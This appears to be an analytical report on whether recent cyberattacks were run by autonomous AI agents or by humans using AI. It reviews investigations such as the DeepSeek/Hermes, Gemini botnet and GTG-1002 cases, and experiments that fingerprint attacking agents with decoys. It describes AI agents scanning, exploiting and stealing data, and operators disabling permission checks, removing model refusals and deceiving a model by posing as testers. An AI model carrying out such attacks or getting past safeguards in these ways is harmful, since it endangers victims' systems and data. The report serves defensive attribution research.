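The Bitcoin transactions are public, and Sysdig published digital fingerprints of ENCFORGE that would let other researchers recognise a copy, but neither could show that an agent ran the attack. To check that, an outside investigator would need the full set of payloads with their times and, ideally, the text that Sysdig planted. The victim's logs could also show whether someone had connected to the database directly.

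### The separate human roles

People who argue over whether a human was "involved" often run together several jobs that a person could have done.

Clark attributes the choice of target to a person, and the password and address that the attacker brought to the second server fit this. It is less clear that anyone chose the Langflow server in June, since an automatic search could have found it. In July, the attacker was at least returning to that server.

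The evidence of a person's involvement is strongest in how the attack was equipped. It had a command-and-control server, almost certainly a working email address and, by July, a finished ransomware program. If an agent was used, somebody also had to give it a model, a harness and a goal. A person could have had AI help with any of this.

A model very probably wrote the payloads in response to earlier results, but a person could have intervened at some points, most likely when the attack moved from the Langflow server to the victim's database. The operator might have put the victim's address and password in the original prompt, or waited to see how the break-in went before supplying them. Clark doesn't say how long the attacker took to change targets. A long gap could be a sign that a person stepped in, and would be much more informative than another quick repair.

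It is unknown whether anyone approved the steps. ENCFORGE only scans for files unless the user adds a separate instruction to encrypt them, so a person could review the results first. But the attacker's last script started a trial run and then went straight on to encryption without checking the results. If a person approved anything at that stage, they approved the whole script at once.

There is no evidence that anyone collected a payment, and the operator probably didn't control the wallet listed in the June note. The July note included a promise to reply by email within 48 hours, but nobody has publicly reported writing to the mailbox, so we don't know whether anyone was reading it.

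## Attacks where investigators saw the attacker's side

Sysdig could not see what passed between JadePuffer's operator and the software that sent the payloads. Those exchanges would show whether anyone approved the payloads. In several other attacks in 2025 and 2026, investigators did have information from the attacker's side. Some found the attacker's files on an unprotected server. In one case the attacker described the method to investigators, and in another the investigator was the company whose model the attacker was using.

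The harness has to keep sending the model the conversation so far, so many harnesses save that conversation as a session log. The log contains the person's first instruction, the model's replies and commands, the output of each command, and anything the person typed later.

If an investigator recovered such a log from the hotel attack described earlier, it would show whether a person or the model decided to send the corrected program. In an agent-driven attack, the log would open with one human message asking for the guest database, followed by dozens of turns containing only text from the model and the hotel's server. If the attack was AI-assisted, a human message would come before almost every command, often with an error pasted into it.

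The harness's settings can be just as useful. If the attacker turned off its requests for permission, nobody was approving individual commands through that harness.

These records have gaps too. An attacker can delete logs or use a second chatbot that the investigator never finds. A logged approval also doesn't show that the person read what they approved.

### The agent that exposed its operator's files

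On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker whose agent had exposed the operation. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in the open-source harness Hermes Agent and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. One order led the agent to start a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder, so anyone on the internet could read the attacker's settings, keys, exploit scripts, target lists and command history, and the agent's session logs.

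Unit 42 reconstructed one session, which it dates to 7 May (a caption reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* gives 5 May). The operator set a task at the start, and Unit 42 recovered no later operator messages. Everything that follows came from the agent.

The agent first targeted Langflow, the tool through which JadePuffer's attacker broke in some weeks later, but tried a newer flaw than that attacker used. It downloaded a public exploit and scanned 84 Langflow servers that it had found with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. One ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit also needed either automatic login or the identifier of a public workflow, and that server offered neither. The agent noted that it was "stuck", put the number of exploitable servers at "probably 0" and decided to look for flaws in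 more widely used software.

Next, the agent compared the number of installations of ten product families and sorted recent exploit code on the website GitHub by popularity. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because 258 GitHub users had starred the exploit. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n installations, of which 25,209 were in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones, checked the version on roughly 40, and found three that were vulnerable. One of the three had the kind of web form the exploit used. The agent then reread the code and found that the exploit needed a form open to visitors who had not logged in, but the forms on this server required a login. It scanned more than 50 other servers without finding a usable form, and the recovered log ends there.

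The evidence that an agent drove the attack in this session is much stronger than any Sysdig had. Unit 42 had the agent's reasons as well as its commands, and saw it abandon one product and pick another without any recorded prompting.

The targets could have seen hardly any of this. The owner of a Langflow server would have seen a scanner send a public exploit, and the owner of an n8n server would have seen a request for the version number. Both would have looked like scripted traffic. The agent's most revealing decision, to switch from Langflow to n8n, happened between targets, so no single target could have recorded it. An investigator who sees only the target's side can therefore miss an agent, as well as mistake something else for one.

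#### Was there only one instruction?

*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, describes an operator who sent one instruction over Telegram and then "walked away". Unit 42 writes more cautiously that it was "unable to recover additional operator input beyond the initial task". The operator may have sent other messages that did not survive, since the log breaks off and the operator had emptied some folders and deleted at least one list of targets. The order that led to the file server also came through Telegram, so the operator gave the agent at least two orders, though perhaps in different sessions.

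The settings favour the stronger reading. Unit 42 found that the operator had removed the permission checks from all four AI tools on the machine, evidently to avoid approving commands one at a time. Qwen Code, another harness, was in a mode called "yolo", for example.

#### The work done by hand

Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets, but that total includes both the agent's targets and the operator's. The recovered session accounts for fewer than 200 of them. The agent didn't compromise anything, and all the confirmed damage came from attacks that Unit 42 classes as manual. The operator stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which manages traffic to a company's applications, and ran commands on 11 marimo notebook servers.

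Unit 42 could tell the agent's attacks from the manual ones because the attempts on Langflow and n8n appear in the agent's session log, along with its reasoning. The other attacks left more conventional evidence, such as custom scanning programs and direct use of exploits. Unit 42 doesn't say how it decided an attack was manual, but presumably the criterion was that the work appeared in the operator's files and command history and not in the agent's log.

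The agent targeted Chinese servers indiscriminately, while in the manual attacks the operator returned to a government body in Malaysia over several days, adjusting the exploit and later hiding behind proxies.

"Manual" here means that the Hermes agent didn't do the work, but another model could have helped. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where the exploits were developed, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". The operator had limited the storage of Codex's replies, and Unit 42 found no chat logs. Some of the damage may therefore have come from AI-assisted work, but Unit 42 could not determine this even with the operator's whole home directory. OpenAI might be able to. It told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to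 the campaign.

The log shows the agent moving on only to n8n, but Unit 42's summary credits it with moving on to all seven vulnerabilities in the report. Infosecurity Magazine repeated this claim. Unit 42's detailed list marks five of the seven as manual, and a sixth is the Langflow flaw that the agent gave up on. The summary could easily leave readers thinking that an agent had broken into the NetScaler devices.

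The claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of analysis in minutes is also hard to reconcile with the log. Comparing ten products, reading two public exploits and checking about 40 servers sounds more like a few days' work for one person.

Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told Cybersecurity Dive that the team didn't know whether the operator had chosen the targets deliberately or worked from a random list.

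Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (12 November 2026) reports that attackers used an open-source agent framework called Cairn to break into organisations autonomously. The agent's failures in May therefore don't show what agents can do now.

### When the operator's messages survive

In the Hermes case, investigators had one human message and then a long period with none. By contrast, TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes over 200 session logs in which a Russian-speaking criminal talks to Google's Gemini almost as a manager talks to an engineer. The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026. The criminal used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line harness, to control eight computers at a dental clinic, among other things.

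The operator asked Gemini in Russian which machines were online or what files were on a doctor's PC. Gemini chose the commands and sent them to the infected computers, and the operator never typed any. By the definitions used here, the operator picked each task and an agent carried it out. At the clinic, there was only a script that checked a server for commands every five seconds and ran them. An investigator there would have found ordinary remote-control malware and little to suggest that a model was sending the commands.

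TrendAI Research measured the division of labour by amount of text, and reports that the operator wrote 11 per cent and the model 89 per cent. (It also says the model wrote twelve times as many words as the operator, but those percentages imply about eight.) However, the amount of text is a poor measure of control. For example, the operator started the largest job in the logs, moving the whole system to a new server, by telling Gemini to "Study the C2 migration".

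The "six minutes" in the title refers to that move. The operator gave the instruction at 12:42, and the new server was running at 12:48. But when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, none of the infected computers had connected to it. At 15:12, Gemini found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told the operator to shut it down. By 15:22 the operator had done so and the computers had reconnected. Getting the system working again took two hours and 40 minutes, and a person had to carry out one of the last steps.

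This attack bears on Sysdig's argument that a human in the loop leaves gaps in the timeline. Part of the long gap here came from a person taking a break, but part came from the agent, which had wrongly treated the job as finished and then took up to 52 minutes to find the fault. Nobody at the clinic could have told these causes apart.

Attacker-side records can also show decisions not to attack, which the target's own records could not. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis could examine the operator's whole setup. The operator had told the agents to work without checking in, so they decided themselves that a Honduran military base was out of scope and skipped it. Acronis thinks the operator might have wanted it as a target.

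Acronis also saw commercial models refuse every request to find or exploit a vulnerability, although they helped build the infrastructure. The operator then switched to locally run models with their refusals removed, which made frequent mistakes. The attacks still caused real breaches, including the theft of medical data. The case supports the theory that JadePuffer's operator used an open-weight model by showing why an attacker would, but it provides no direct evidence that JadePuffer's operator did.

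### Files without the conversation

An exposed server doesn't always contain session logs. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat research group, reported on a Chinese-speaking criminal group it calls UAT-10147, which manipulates search results and steals data. Talos noticed an infected machine contacting a download server and found that the server's folders were open to the public.

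The files included a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack, which the group had split into 17 parts. They also included a nine-section guide to exploiting a flaw in websites built with Microsoft's ASP.NET, and Python scripts that implement it. Talos attributes the guide and scripts to an AI tool. The last section of the guide records an actual break-in, with the victim's server names and keys.

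These files give a good idea of how the group worked, but they don't record how anyone made decisions. For example, the guide says that making the server pause is a useless way to check whether the exploit has worked, and recommends having the server contact an outside address instead. Somebody or something had learned this by trial and error. Talos credits the attacker with the discovery but describes the guide as AI-written. The guide contains only the lesson, whereas a session log could show whether the person or the model noticed the problem and which of them proposed the new test.

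It is also unclear who was supposed to read the guide. Talos takes it as instructions for the human attacker, which would fit an AI-assisted attack in which a person carried out the steps. But the dental clinic's attacker kept similar guides in plain English for the next AI session to follow, so this one may also have been written for an agent.

The group also installed PentestGPT, a tool that uses an LLM to test systems for weaknesses, and used it to scan websites, run exploits and break into at least one site. On Windows servers, however, the group often used fixed scripts to install its malware, and sometimes set it up by hand.

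Talos concludes that the group was moving from AI-assisted scripting towards "semi-autonomous offensive orchestration". It has moderate-to-high confidence that the group belongs to a new class of criminals who use agentic AI. "Semi-autonomous" may be right for the PentestGPT attacks. For the rest, "AI-assisted" is the safer label, because the files show only that a model supplied code and advice. Talos reports no prompts or session logs that would show a model choosing the steps.

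### What an attacker said about the method

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker told Unit 42 during negotiations that they had used frontier AI models and agent frameworks built for attacks. The break-in took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that teams of people would have needed around two weeks.

Such a statement is weaker evidence than a confession, because it wasn't against the attacker's interest. The attacker was trying to extract money, and a victim who believes that a swarm of AI agents has searched the whole network may be more inclined to think that the attacker has found everything worth stealing, and to pay. Claiming to have used the latest models is also an easy boast.

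Other evidence supports it, though. Unit 42 saw simultaneous calls to several AI models, and structured text files that passed information between agents and from one session to the next. It also found scripts that it judged AI-generated with high confidence. The text files are better evidence, because notes written for another agent make little sense if a person was deciding on each command. The attacker also left an 80-page report on the victim's security, which Unit 42 says the attacker told an agent to write. A model could write that in minutes, but it could also do so for a person using a chatbot.

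The attacker was probably telling the truth about using agents, but the statement is much less informative about how closely the attacker supervised them. Unit 42 writes that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but its report's title calls the attack AI-assisted, and a caption says the human "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions". Unit 42 doesn't identify those decisions or explain how it knows who made them, and nothing it quotes from the negotiations addresses this.

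In the Unit 42 case, the attacker stole cloud keys and used them to run the victim's own AI services for later stages of the attack. If the victim's account kept copies of prompts, those copies would include part of the attacker's conversation with the models. Unit 42 doesn't say whether it recovered any. JadePuffer's attacker also searched for keys to LLM services, but Sysdig has not reported that the attacker used them.

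### The model provider's view of GTG-1002

A company that runs a model for its customers can see what they ask it to do, even if they leave no files on an open server. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful.

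The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They chose a target, and the system split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Only someone with access to the prompts could have learned about this deception.

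#### Counting the human decisions

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic put the number of human decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The operators approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further into the network, and the final choice of data to take.

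The percentages are imprecise because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work or effort. It says it based the split on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It also gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the total time is between 3 and 5 per cent, whether calculated from the lower figures or the upper ones. So either "effort" means something other than time here, or people did more in other parts of the campaign.

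Anthropic relied heavily on pace, which is odd because it could see the prompts. It argues that a peak of several requests per second "proves" that the AI was working autonomously. That rate rules out a person typing each request, but a person could still approve a batch and let it run, and Anthropic describes people doing roughly that. Its post originally gave the peak as thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

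The number of decision points is more useful than the percentages for understanding JadePuffer. GTG-1002's operators stepped in when the attack was about to enter a new stage and left everything within a stage to Claude. Fixing a failed login would fall within a stage. If JadePuffer's operator had supervised the attack the same way, approving the move to the victim's database and later the encryption, Sysdig would still have recorded a 31-second repair made without human involvement.

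Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. These errors make it a little more plausible that a model invented the backup in JadePuffer's code comment.

#### Could anyone check it?

Outside experts were unimpressed when the report appeared. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) notes that Anthropic didn't answer the site's requests for technical details and published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont saw the missing indicators as a sign that the company didn't want others to challenge its account.

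Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes a different objection from Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group. Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that constantly frustrated everyone else. His doubt was reasonable in November 2025 but is now outdated. Without relying on Anthropic's account, Unit 42, TrendAI Research and Acronis have since examined attackers' own systems and found agents carrying out long chains of tasks.

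The complaint about checking is still valid. Anthropic probably had one of the most complete records of a model's part in an attack of any investigator discussed here, but outsiders could check very little of it. Indicators would have helped others confirm that the attacks happened, but not the 80 to 90 per cent figure or the four to six decisions. The evidence for those is in the account records, which Anthropic can't easily publish. Anthropic also has competing interests, because the story advertises what Claude can do but is embarrassing because Claude did it for spies.

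Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does include indicators for several cases. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one group, which Anthropic suspects consists of two Chinese students and their associates, the agents kept researching vulnerabilities while their owners were away.

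A provider also sees only part of an attack. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's use of Claude, but not what the operators said to each other or asked other models. According to the September report, attackers increasingly run their agents on stolen keys, so the activity appears under the name of the key's owner. One criminal switched to a victim's keys mid-attack. A provider that searched its logs for JadePuffer might therefore find the conversation split across the accounts of several innocent customers.

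### Comparing the vantage points

The table sets JadePuffer beside the six cases in which investigators had some view of the attacker's side.

| Case | What investigators saw | What it showed about human steering | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Hermes | The operator's files and settings, and the agent's session log | One recovered task, after which the agent chose products and targets; all confirmed damage came from manual work | Deleted files, chats with Codex, any lost messages |
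| Dental clinic botnet | Over 200 session logs with the operator's messages | The operator chose the tasks and the agent chose the commands | Anything done outside Gemini |
| BOSSAI | The operator's whole setup | The operator told the agents to work without asking | The operator's aims |
| UAT-10147 | Guides, scripts and target lists on an open server | People used a model's code and advice, and did some steps by hand | Prompts, and who decided on most steps |
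| AI ransomware case | Traces of agents, and the attacker's statement | The attacker set the goals and left most of the execution to agents | How often the attacker stepped in |
| GTG-1002 | The group's use of Claude | People approved perhaps four to six major decisions per campaign | Activity outside Claude; outsiders couldn't check the rest |
| JadePuffer | Payloads and their times, recorded on one attacked server | Nothing directly | The prompt, settings, model and any approvals |

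Of these cases, JadePuffer has the least evidence of human steering, though not the least evidence overall. Clark published more of the attacker's code than most of these investigators did, with times to the second. But Sysdig's researchers reported no open folders or session logs on the server where they fetched ENCFORGE, while Talos and Unit 42 got most of their evidence from servers the attackers had left open.

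A longer list of the attacker's techniques wouldn't make up for the missing logs. Security firms usually sort techniques with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity fitted the catalogue's existing categories. None of those categories covers an agent choosing the steps by itself, which Anthropic thinks made the GTG-1002 attack distinctive. An attack run by a person and one run by an agent can therefore have identical entries in the catalogue.

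The other cases make Sysdig's interpretation more believable. In most of them, a person set the goal and an agent worked through many steps without help. In two, the operator had deliberately set up the agent not to consult them, which was not unusual by June 2026. But these cases are not a representative sample, because investigators saw the attacker's side through the operator's carelessness or because the model's provider was monitoring its use. Agents may also be more likely than people to expose the operator, as the Hermes agent did, so agent-driven attacks could be over-represented among the attacks investigators can study.

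Records of the same attack from both the attacker's side and the target's would help most. An investigator could judge from the target's record alone whether an agent was in charge, then check the answer against the attacker's log. None of these investigators has published both records for one attack. Unit 42 may have come close in the ransomware case, where it worked inside the victim's network and found notes that the agents had written for each other, but it has released few details of either.

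## Experiments on recognising agents from their traces

Researchers who launch the attacks themselves have the attacker's records as well as the target's, so they can check whether the target's records correctly identify the attacker. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026. The closest to Sysdig's situation is *Say Shibboleth*, in which Pasquini and colleagues attacked their own decoy servers with AI agents. They then tried to identify the model and harness behind each attack using only the requests that reached the decoys and the commands that the agents ran there.

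### Decoys that require an answer

The title comes from a story in the Book of Judges in which a speaker's pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed who they were. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that lead an agent to reveal itself in a similar way. Each decoy holds something an attacker would want, and most require the agent to supply some information to get it.

One decoy is a server for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. It holds keys and a database password for electricity substations. To open a session, the agent must give the name of the model it runs on. It must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Companies often require such paperwork before anyone alters an important system, so the requests look routine.

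Asking for the model's name in a required field worked much better than asking through a prompt injection. Five models attacked the MCP decoy three times each and gave their real names in 14 of the 15 runs. Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the required field with a published prompt injection and got no real names in 30 runs. In the runs they analysed, every agent recognised the injection during the attack, and more than half then called the server a honeypot or trap. This supports Clark's preference for planted text that helps an agent with its task over text that gives it orders.

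### Measuring how well a decoy separates attackers

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the attacker has to enter something a gate. A gate is useful if different attackers enter different things. To express this as a number, they use the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over every possible input x, of |P(x) − Q(x)|

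The distance between two attackers is 0 if they are equally likely to enter any given input, and 1 if they never enter the same input. A gate's score is the average distance over all pairs of attackers.

As an example, suppose that three agents attack a login form and try one of two usernames:

| | "admin" | "root" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 20% |
| Agent B | 30% | 70% |
| Agent C | 80% | 20% |

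The distance between A and B is half of 0.5 + 0.5, which is 0.5. B and C are also 0.5 apart, and the distance between A and C is 0. The form's score is the average of the three distances, or about 0.33. If an analyst knew that the attacker was either A or B, with equal chances, the best guess from one username would be right 75 per cent of the time. If the attacker was either A or C, the username would not help. If the form asked for a model name instead, and each agent always gave its own, the score would be 1 and one answer would identify the agent.

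Nobody can calculate this score for free text, because nobody can list every note a model might write and how likely each one is. Comparing a few samples word for word wouldn't work either, since two notes by the same model rarely match. Pasquini and colleagues therefore had another AI agent try to sort the records of test attacks by attacker, and redesigned the decoys according to how well it did. They also asked the attacking agents afterwards whether they had suspected a trap.

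Such a decoy might not have settled the JadePuffer case. DeepSeek would write the notes both for an agent running it and for a person using a DeepSeek chatbot, so the distance between the two would be close to 0. A gate could therefore be excellent at telling DeepSeek from Claude without being able to tell whether a person was involved.

### A name first, then the writing

Pasquini and colleagues identify the model in two steps. They first look for a valid declaration, meaning a name that has the right format, belongs to an LLM and isn't on their list of placeholders and retired models. If the attacker gave several valid names, they use the first. If the attacker gave none, they compare the attacker's writing with samples from known models.

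They need the list because agents gave false names in 32 per cent of runs, even when nobody had told them to. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 tried the names of six older models before giving its own. Thirteen of the 15 models tested gave the name of one old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. Accepting the first name given would have identified the right model in 76 per cent of runs, compared with 89 per cent for the first valid name.

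Pasquini and colleagues think the agents may have used these names because the names are common in training data. This makes it a little more plausible that JadePuffer's Bitcoin address also came from a model's training data.

The second step splits the attacker's writing into overlapping fragments of two to five characters and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It then compares the resulting profile with a profile for each known model and picks the closest match.

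The table shows how often each method picked the right model out of 15. A random guess would be right about 7 per cent of the time. The change desk is a decoy where agents must get approval to change a system.

| Decoy | Name only | Writing only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |

Pasquini and colleagues also tested the method on harnesses and types of task left out of the training data. Accuracy was still between 90 and 92 per cent with the two steps together, but fell to as low as 36 per cent with writing alone. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from agents giving their real names, which an attacker can easily prevent.

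#### Agents with orders to hide their names

In a separate test on the change desk, Pasquini and colleagues told six models never to reveal what they were and to give a particular false name if asked. The agents gave the false name in 92 per cent of runs. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95 to 8 per cent, and the two-step method did just as badly because it trusts any valid name. Accuracy from writing alone barely changed, going from 81 to 77 per cent. (These figures are higher than those in the table partly because this was an easier test, with fewer models attacking and only one type of task.)

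Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a declared name only if they have writing samples from that model. This raised the accuracy of the two-step method from 8 to 79 per cent, but only because the three false names they used all belonged to models they had no samples from. An attacker who chose the name of a well-known model they did have samples from would get past this check. The agents also had no instructions to disguise their writing, and an attacker who knew about the method could add some.

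### Signs of the harness

Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy to identify the harness from side effects of how the software works. A log on the server leaks three credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide the middle of anything that looks like a password before the model sees it. Hermes Agent, the harness in the DeepSeek case that Unit 42 investigated, hides two of the three. OpenClaw hides a different two, while OpenCode and Claude Code hide none. Which credential the attacker sends back, and whether part of it is missing, can therefore reveal the harness.

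The decoy also delays one reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another. Pasquini and colleagues worked out the rules for telling harnesses apart from the harnesses' code before running the test. The rules identified the correct harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs. Half of the misses were in short attacks of four to six requests, which provided too little evidence.

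These clues bear more directly on JadePuffer than writing style does. A person copying commands between a terminal and an ordinary chatbot would normally see the whole password. A password that came back with its middle missing, in the form Hermes Agent uses, would be strong evidence that the attacker was using that harness, but it wouldn't show whether a person had approved the commands. The absence of this sign would mean little, since two of the four harnesses hide nothing.

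Clark reports no clues of this kind for JadePuffer, but Sysdig could still try the writing comparison on the comments in the payloads. It would need to let agents based on different models attack a copy of the Langflow server and see which model's comments were most similar to JadePuffer's. With hundreds of payloads, this might help Sysdig decide which company to ask for records, although the low scores for writing alone suggest that the comparison could easily pick the wrong model.

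Pasquini and colleagues have begun putting their decoys on the internet, and report that one identified a real attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The identification may be right, but they can't check it as they could in the experiments.

### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

An ordinary server may keep a record of the shell commands an attacker runs. *Trace*, a 2026 study by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, used such commands to identify the models behind agents that were attacking a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, *Trace* identified the correct model family in 98 per cent of sessions, with seven models to choose from. Identification is unlikely to be as accurate in a real investigation.

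The test was closed, meaning that one of the seven models was always the right answer. A real attacker might use a model outside this set, such as an open-weight model retrained to remove its refusals. A classifier that can only choose among the seven would then misidentify it.

The training and test sessions also came from the same scenario, modelled on a hacking competition, and the task never varied. A classifier could learn how each model handles that server without learning anything that holds elsewhere. *Trace* included only one model from each family, so it doesn't show whether another model from the same family would behave similarly enough to be recognised.

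In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models browse the web as agents, answering questions on Wikipedia and doing shopping tasks on Amazon. They recorded each agent's clicks, scrolling and key presses, and the time between these actions, then trained classifiers to recognise the models from this data. They measured performance with F1, a score that falls when a classifier misses a model or mistakes another for it. When all the models used the same harness, F1 was 0.96 for the easiest model to recognise on one set of tasks and 0.45 for the hardest on another.

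Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one harness and tested it on another, where it did little better than guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier therefore learns to recognise a model in a particular harness, so investigators would need samples from that combination. An attacker with a custom harness could make those samples impossible to get.

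They also tested whether a classifier could detect that an agent was using a model it hadn't been trained on. For most agents it did better than chance, but often not by much. Seed-2.0-Lite, which had been the easiest model to recognise, was among the hardest to detect as unfamiliar, and the classifier did worse than chance with it on three of the four sets of tasks. A confident match with a known model may therefore mean very little if the classifier wasn't trained on the attacker's model.

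Timing was the most useful clue in this study. Random delays between actions made the agents much harder to recognise, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did. Investigators could retrain a classifier this way only if they knew about the delays and had delayed sessions to train on.

Even correctly identifying the agent used in an attack might reveal little about who operated it. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study of AI agents imitating known hacking groups, warns that different attackers may become hard to tell apart if they use agents with the same training data and tools, for example because their network scans and login attempts are identical. This is consistent with *Trace*, because two criminals using the same model could leave very similar commands while a third, using another model, stands out.

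### Is the attacker an agent at all?

*Say Shibboleth*, *Trace* and *Known By Their Actions* all assume that an agent is at work and identify which one. Lugoloobi and colleagues state this assumption and treat the detection of agents as a separate problem. The two-step method in *Say Shibboleth* cannot classify a writer as human. If an intruder typed the three notes by hand and declared no valid model, the method would still match the writing to the closest LLM. Sysdig had to determine whether an agent was attacking at all.

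*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 students with seven browsing agents as they booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post on the same decoy website. A classifier based on their behaviour reached an F1 of 0.999. The agents were easy to recognise because they pasted text or typed faster than a person could, moved the pointer straight to its target and scrolled in sudden jumps.

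None of these signs would appear in an attack like JadePuffer's, in which the attacker sent Python code to a server without using a browser. The study also didn't include agents whose users approved each action, so it can't show whether a person's supervision would have been visible.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested four detectors whose only categories were "human" and "bot". Three of the four classed between 30 and 39 per cent of agent sessions as human. With a third category for agents, their classifiers recognised every agent, even when it replayed real people's mouse movements.

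The perfect score is less informative than it sounds, partly because the people and the agents did different tasks. The people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while the agents filled in forms, read articles and did other tasks. Choudhary and colleagues also found that the sign that distinguished the agents came from Playwright, the tool that controlled the browser, and was "not evidence of agent reasoning". An ordinary script that used Playwright would presumably leave the same sign, but they didn't test this because they generated their bot sessions from statistical distributions.

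*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) studies how companies can find unauthorised agents on their own computers. In its "behavioural twin" test, an agent and an ordinary program take the same steps, with the same pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour flag both or neither. The study's detector can tell them apart because only the agent connects to an LLM provider. This works on the computer where the agent runs, but in an attack like JadePuffer's that would normally be the attacker's machine, which Sysdig couldn't see.

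People who act efficiently can also resemble agents. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that sells bot detection, found that most of the people its model mistook for agents had opened a page, clicked one link and left. An intruder who knows what to look for may leave a similarly short and direct record.

#### The comparison that is missing

An experiment to test Sysdig's conclusion would have to compare the traces that agents and people using chatbots leave on the same target. No published study appears to have done this for an attack. The closest is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which followed 41 participants who could use an AI assistant in a live hacking competition, and gave the same challenges to four autonomous agents. The agents beat most of the human teams and would have come second overall. The study compared how well people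 and agents performed and examined what people thought of the AI, but it didn't test whether someone who saw only the target's records could tell the two apart.

This gap is unsurprising in such a new field. In a May report on detecting attacks by AI agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) wrote that knowledge of what these attacks look like was "almost entirely lacking". They recommended that people who already run honeypots start collecting data on agents.

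A suitable trial would use a copy of JadePuffer's two servers, with harmless data and a few built-in faults like the one that broke the first login. Five kinds of attacker would get the same goal:

- experienced intruders working without AI
- scripts written in advance by people who know the software but not these particular servers
- people who copy commands and results between a chatbot and the server
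- agents that need a person's approval for every command
- agents that work alone

The last three groups would use the same models, so that analysts couldn't tell them apart by writing style. For each attack, analysts would see only the target's records. They would judge first whether an LLM wrote the commands and then, separately, whether a person was making decisions between them. The researchers would check both judgements against the attackers' logs and publish the errors for each group. Any classifier would have to be tested on people and models absent from its training data.

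The trial would need many participants to establish a low error rate. If a test mistakes none of n randomly sampled people for agents, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). For 56 people, the number in *FP-Agent*, that is about 5 per cent. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 people would look like an agent, the researchers would need to test about 300 people with no mistakes. Repeated sessions by the same person would add less evidence than sessions by new people, because a person tends to behave similarly each time.

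Analysts would probably do well on the first judgement and much worse on the second. They might recognise some of the people using chatbots by their delays. The agents waiting for approval would be harder to tell from those working alone, especially if the people approving commands got bored and stopped reading them.

### Why a good test can mislead

An analyst also needs to know how common agents are among attackers, because false alarms can outnumber real agents when agents are as rare as they were on Palisade's honeypot. Agents are surely much more common now, but nobody has published a reliable figure for their share of attackers.

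In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 attackers break into a set of honeypots. Of these, 100 are agents, 500 are people using chatbots, and the rest are scripts or people working without AI. An analyst's test for commands written by an LLM flags 90 per cent of the attackers whose commands came from an LLM and 1 per cent of the others. The analyst then runs a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

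| | Attackers | Flagged by the first test | Flagged by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| People using chatbots | 500 | 450 | 405 |
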